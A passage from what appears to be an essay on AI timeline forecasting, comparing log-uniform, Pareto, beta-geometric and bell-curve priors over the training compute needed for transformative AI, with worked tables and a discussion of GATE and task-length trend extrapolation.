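All of these distributions give a special role to some high level of compute. A Pareto distribution does not. Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, proposed one for AI, but it is a distribution over years rather than FLOP, and the event is the moment when researchers can see how much further work AGI needs. In their metaphor, which MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) quotes, they predict when the plane will start taxiing to the runway, not when it will take off. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the risks of advanced AI.)

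One of their justifications is dimensional analysis. Suppose researchers have worked for t years without reaching that point, and nothing else is known about the timescale. The chance that they will still not have reached it after T years in total can then depend only on the ratio T/t. Call that chance S(T/t). To go from 50 years to 200 without success, they have to go from 50 to 100 and then from 100 to 200, so S(4) = S(2) × S(2). The same holds for any other pair of ratios, and only a power of the ratio satisfies it:

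P(no success by T, given none by t) = (t/T)^α.

α is the shape parameter, and a larger α means earlier success. Fallenstein and Mennen also derive the Pareto distribution by assuming that the chance of success per year is constant but unknown, so each year of failure lowers the estimate of that chance.

The same formula works for compute, with FLOP in place of years, but it needs a different α. For years, α = 1 is a natural choice, and counting from the first AI workshop in 1956, it gives a 5% chance of success in the four years after 2026. Applied to compute, α = 1 gives each order of magnitude a 90% chance of being enough. To match the log-uniform prior's initial 1/17 per order of magnitude, α has to be about 0.026.

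Cotton-Barratt sees no obvious way to choose α from first principles and suggests estimating it from a broad class of problems that people have solved. He thinks most people would find it easier to judge the width of a range. This is a practical advantage of the log-uniform prior. Another weakness of the Pareto distribution is that it gives no probability to a problem being unsolvable, so a forecaster who uses it has to reserve some for that separately.

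Davidson's main models come from another family, the beta-geometric distributions. In Open Philanthropy's copy of his report, he applies them to the time people have spent trying to develop AGI, the number of researchers, and compute. He chooses their parameters by comparing AGI with other ambitious projects and by using common sense.

A beta-geometric distribution treats research as a series of trials with the same unknown chance of success. The forecaster starts by spreading belief over possible values of that chance, and each failure shifts belief towards lower values. In the simplest version, if the first trial has a 1/N chance of success, the trial after n failures has a 1/(N + n) chance.

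To compare this with the other priors, count each order of magnitude of compute as one trial (a simplification for illustration) and start all three at 1/17 when the frontier is at 10^24:

| Prior | Chance for the next order of magnitude after n failures | At 10^27 | Next three orders of magnitude | By 10^41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, nothing reserved | 1/(17 − n) | 7.1% | 21% | 100% |
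| Pareto | 1/17 | 5.9% | 17% | 57% |
| Beta-geometric | 1/(17 + n) | 5.0% | 14% | 42% |

Over three orders of magnitude of training compute, the beta-geometric forecast is a third lower than the log-uniform one. Over fourteen, the log-uniform forecast reaches 100%, while the beta-geometric forecast is somewhat below 50%.

Past training runs provide almost no evidence about which of the two priors is right. Before the frontier moved from 10^24 to 10^27, the log-uniform prior gave an 82% chance that those runs would fail to produce transformative AI, and the beta-geometric prior gave 84%. A forecaster who began with equal confidence in both should now favour the beta-geometric prior by only 51% to 49%.

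Davidson's most sophisticated analysis does this kind of updating with a hyperprior, a distribution over several distributions. He gives each distribution a starting weight and adjusts the weights according to how probable each made it that nobody would develop AGI by the end of 2020. This works better when the distributions give different probabilities to past outcomes. If the rival to the log-uniform prior had given a 50% chance of success between 10^24 and 10^27, its weight would have fallen from 50% to 38%.

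Davidson's log-uniform forecast is 22%, and his central estimate is 8%. Only part of that gap comes from the shape of the distributions, because his other models also use different inputs.

### How much the shape changes the forecast

The next table compares the shapes over three orders of magnitude of growth. All the bell curves are in log compute. The middle column starts from a frontier of 10^27 FLOP. The last column starts from 10^29.9 FLOP, the same frontier converted to its equivalent under 2020 methods. It is for a forecaster who thinks the distribution describes 2020 methods and the algorithmic gains since then count in full.

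| Shape | From 10^27 to 10^30 | From 10^29.9 to 10^32.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, nothing reserved | 21% | 27% |
| Log-uniform with a 20% spike at 10^41 | 16% | 20% |
| Bell curve centred on 10^32.5, standard deviation 4 | 20% | 38% |
| Bell curve centred on 10^32.5, standard deviation 2.5 | 15% | 49% |
| Bell curve with Cotra's median, 10% for no amount | 9% | 23% |
| Pareto | 17% | 17% |
| Beta-geometric | 14% | 12% |

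From 10^27, replacing the flat prior with a wide bell curve around the same midpoint barely changes the forecast, and even the narrower one lowers it only from 21% to 15%. The position of the peak matters much more. With a standard deviation of four orders of magnitude, a bell curve centred on 10^30 gives 35%, and one centred on 10^35 gives 8%. The log-uniform prior has no peak, but its midpoint of 10^32.5 has a similar influence, and the choice of bounds alone determines that midpoint.

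From 10^29.9, however, the bell curves centred on 10^32.5 give much higher forecasts than the flat prior, because the frontier is about to cross their peaks. The narrower one gives the highest forecast, although it gave one of the lowest from 10^27. A critic who wants more probability in the middle of the range is therefore arguing for a higher forecast over the next few years, unless algorithmic gains count for much less than they seem to or the middle is well above 10^32.5.

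GATE, an economic model of AI automation that Epoch AI published in 2025, puts the middle much higher, at 10^36.5 FLOP for full automation, with a range from 10^33 to 10^41. If that range contains 90% of a bell curve, a frontier that grows from 10^27 to 10^30 FLOP has well under a 1% chance of reaching the requirement. The chance is low partly because full automation is a more demanding target than an effect comparable to the industrial revolution. In GATE, AI takes over some tasks long before it can do all of them, so the economy could change dramatically well below 10^36.5 FLOP.

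Some forecasters avoid choosing a distribution over compute. They measure tasks by how long they take a skilled person, track the longest ones AI systems can complete, and extend the trend. In *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, Kwa stands by the main estimates of a paper that did this. The length of the tasks doubled every six to seven months, and if that continues, in 2030 AI systems will complete tasks that take a skilled person one working month (167 hours).

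This approach replaces the compute requirement with another unknown threshold, the length of task that AI has to manage before it transforms the economy. Uncertainty about this threshold may matter less, though, because AI would cross the range of possible values sooner. A thirty-year career is about 360 times as long as a working month, a difference of eight and a half doublings, which would take four to five years at the same rate. Fourteen orders of magnitude of effective compute would take about fourteen years, even at the recent pace of one order of magnitude a year.

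The measurements also have problems. Kwa says the team did the least work that would give a reasonably robust result, because designing the tasks and timing people on them was so expensive. Without one set of lower-quality tasks, the margins of error become very wide. Kwa is increasingly worried about the benchmark because AI systems can now complete most of its tasks, which makes it harder to tell whether the trend is continuing.
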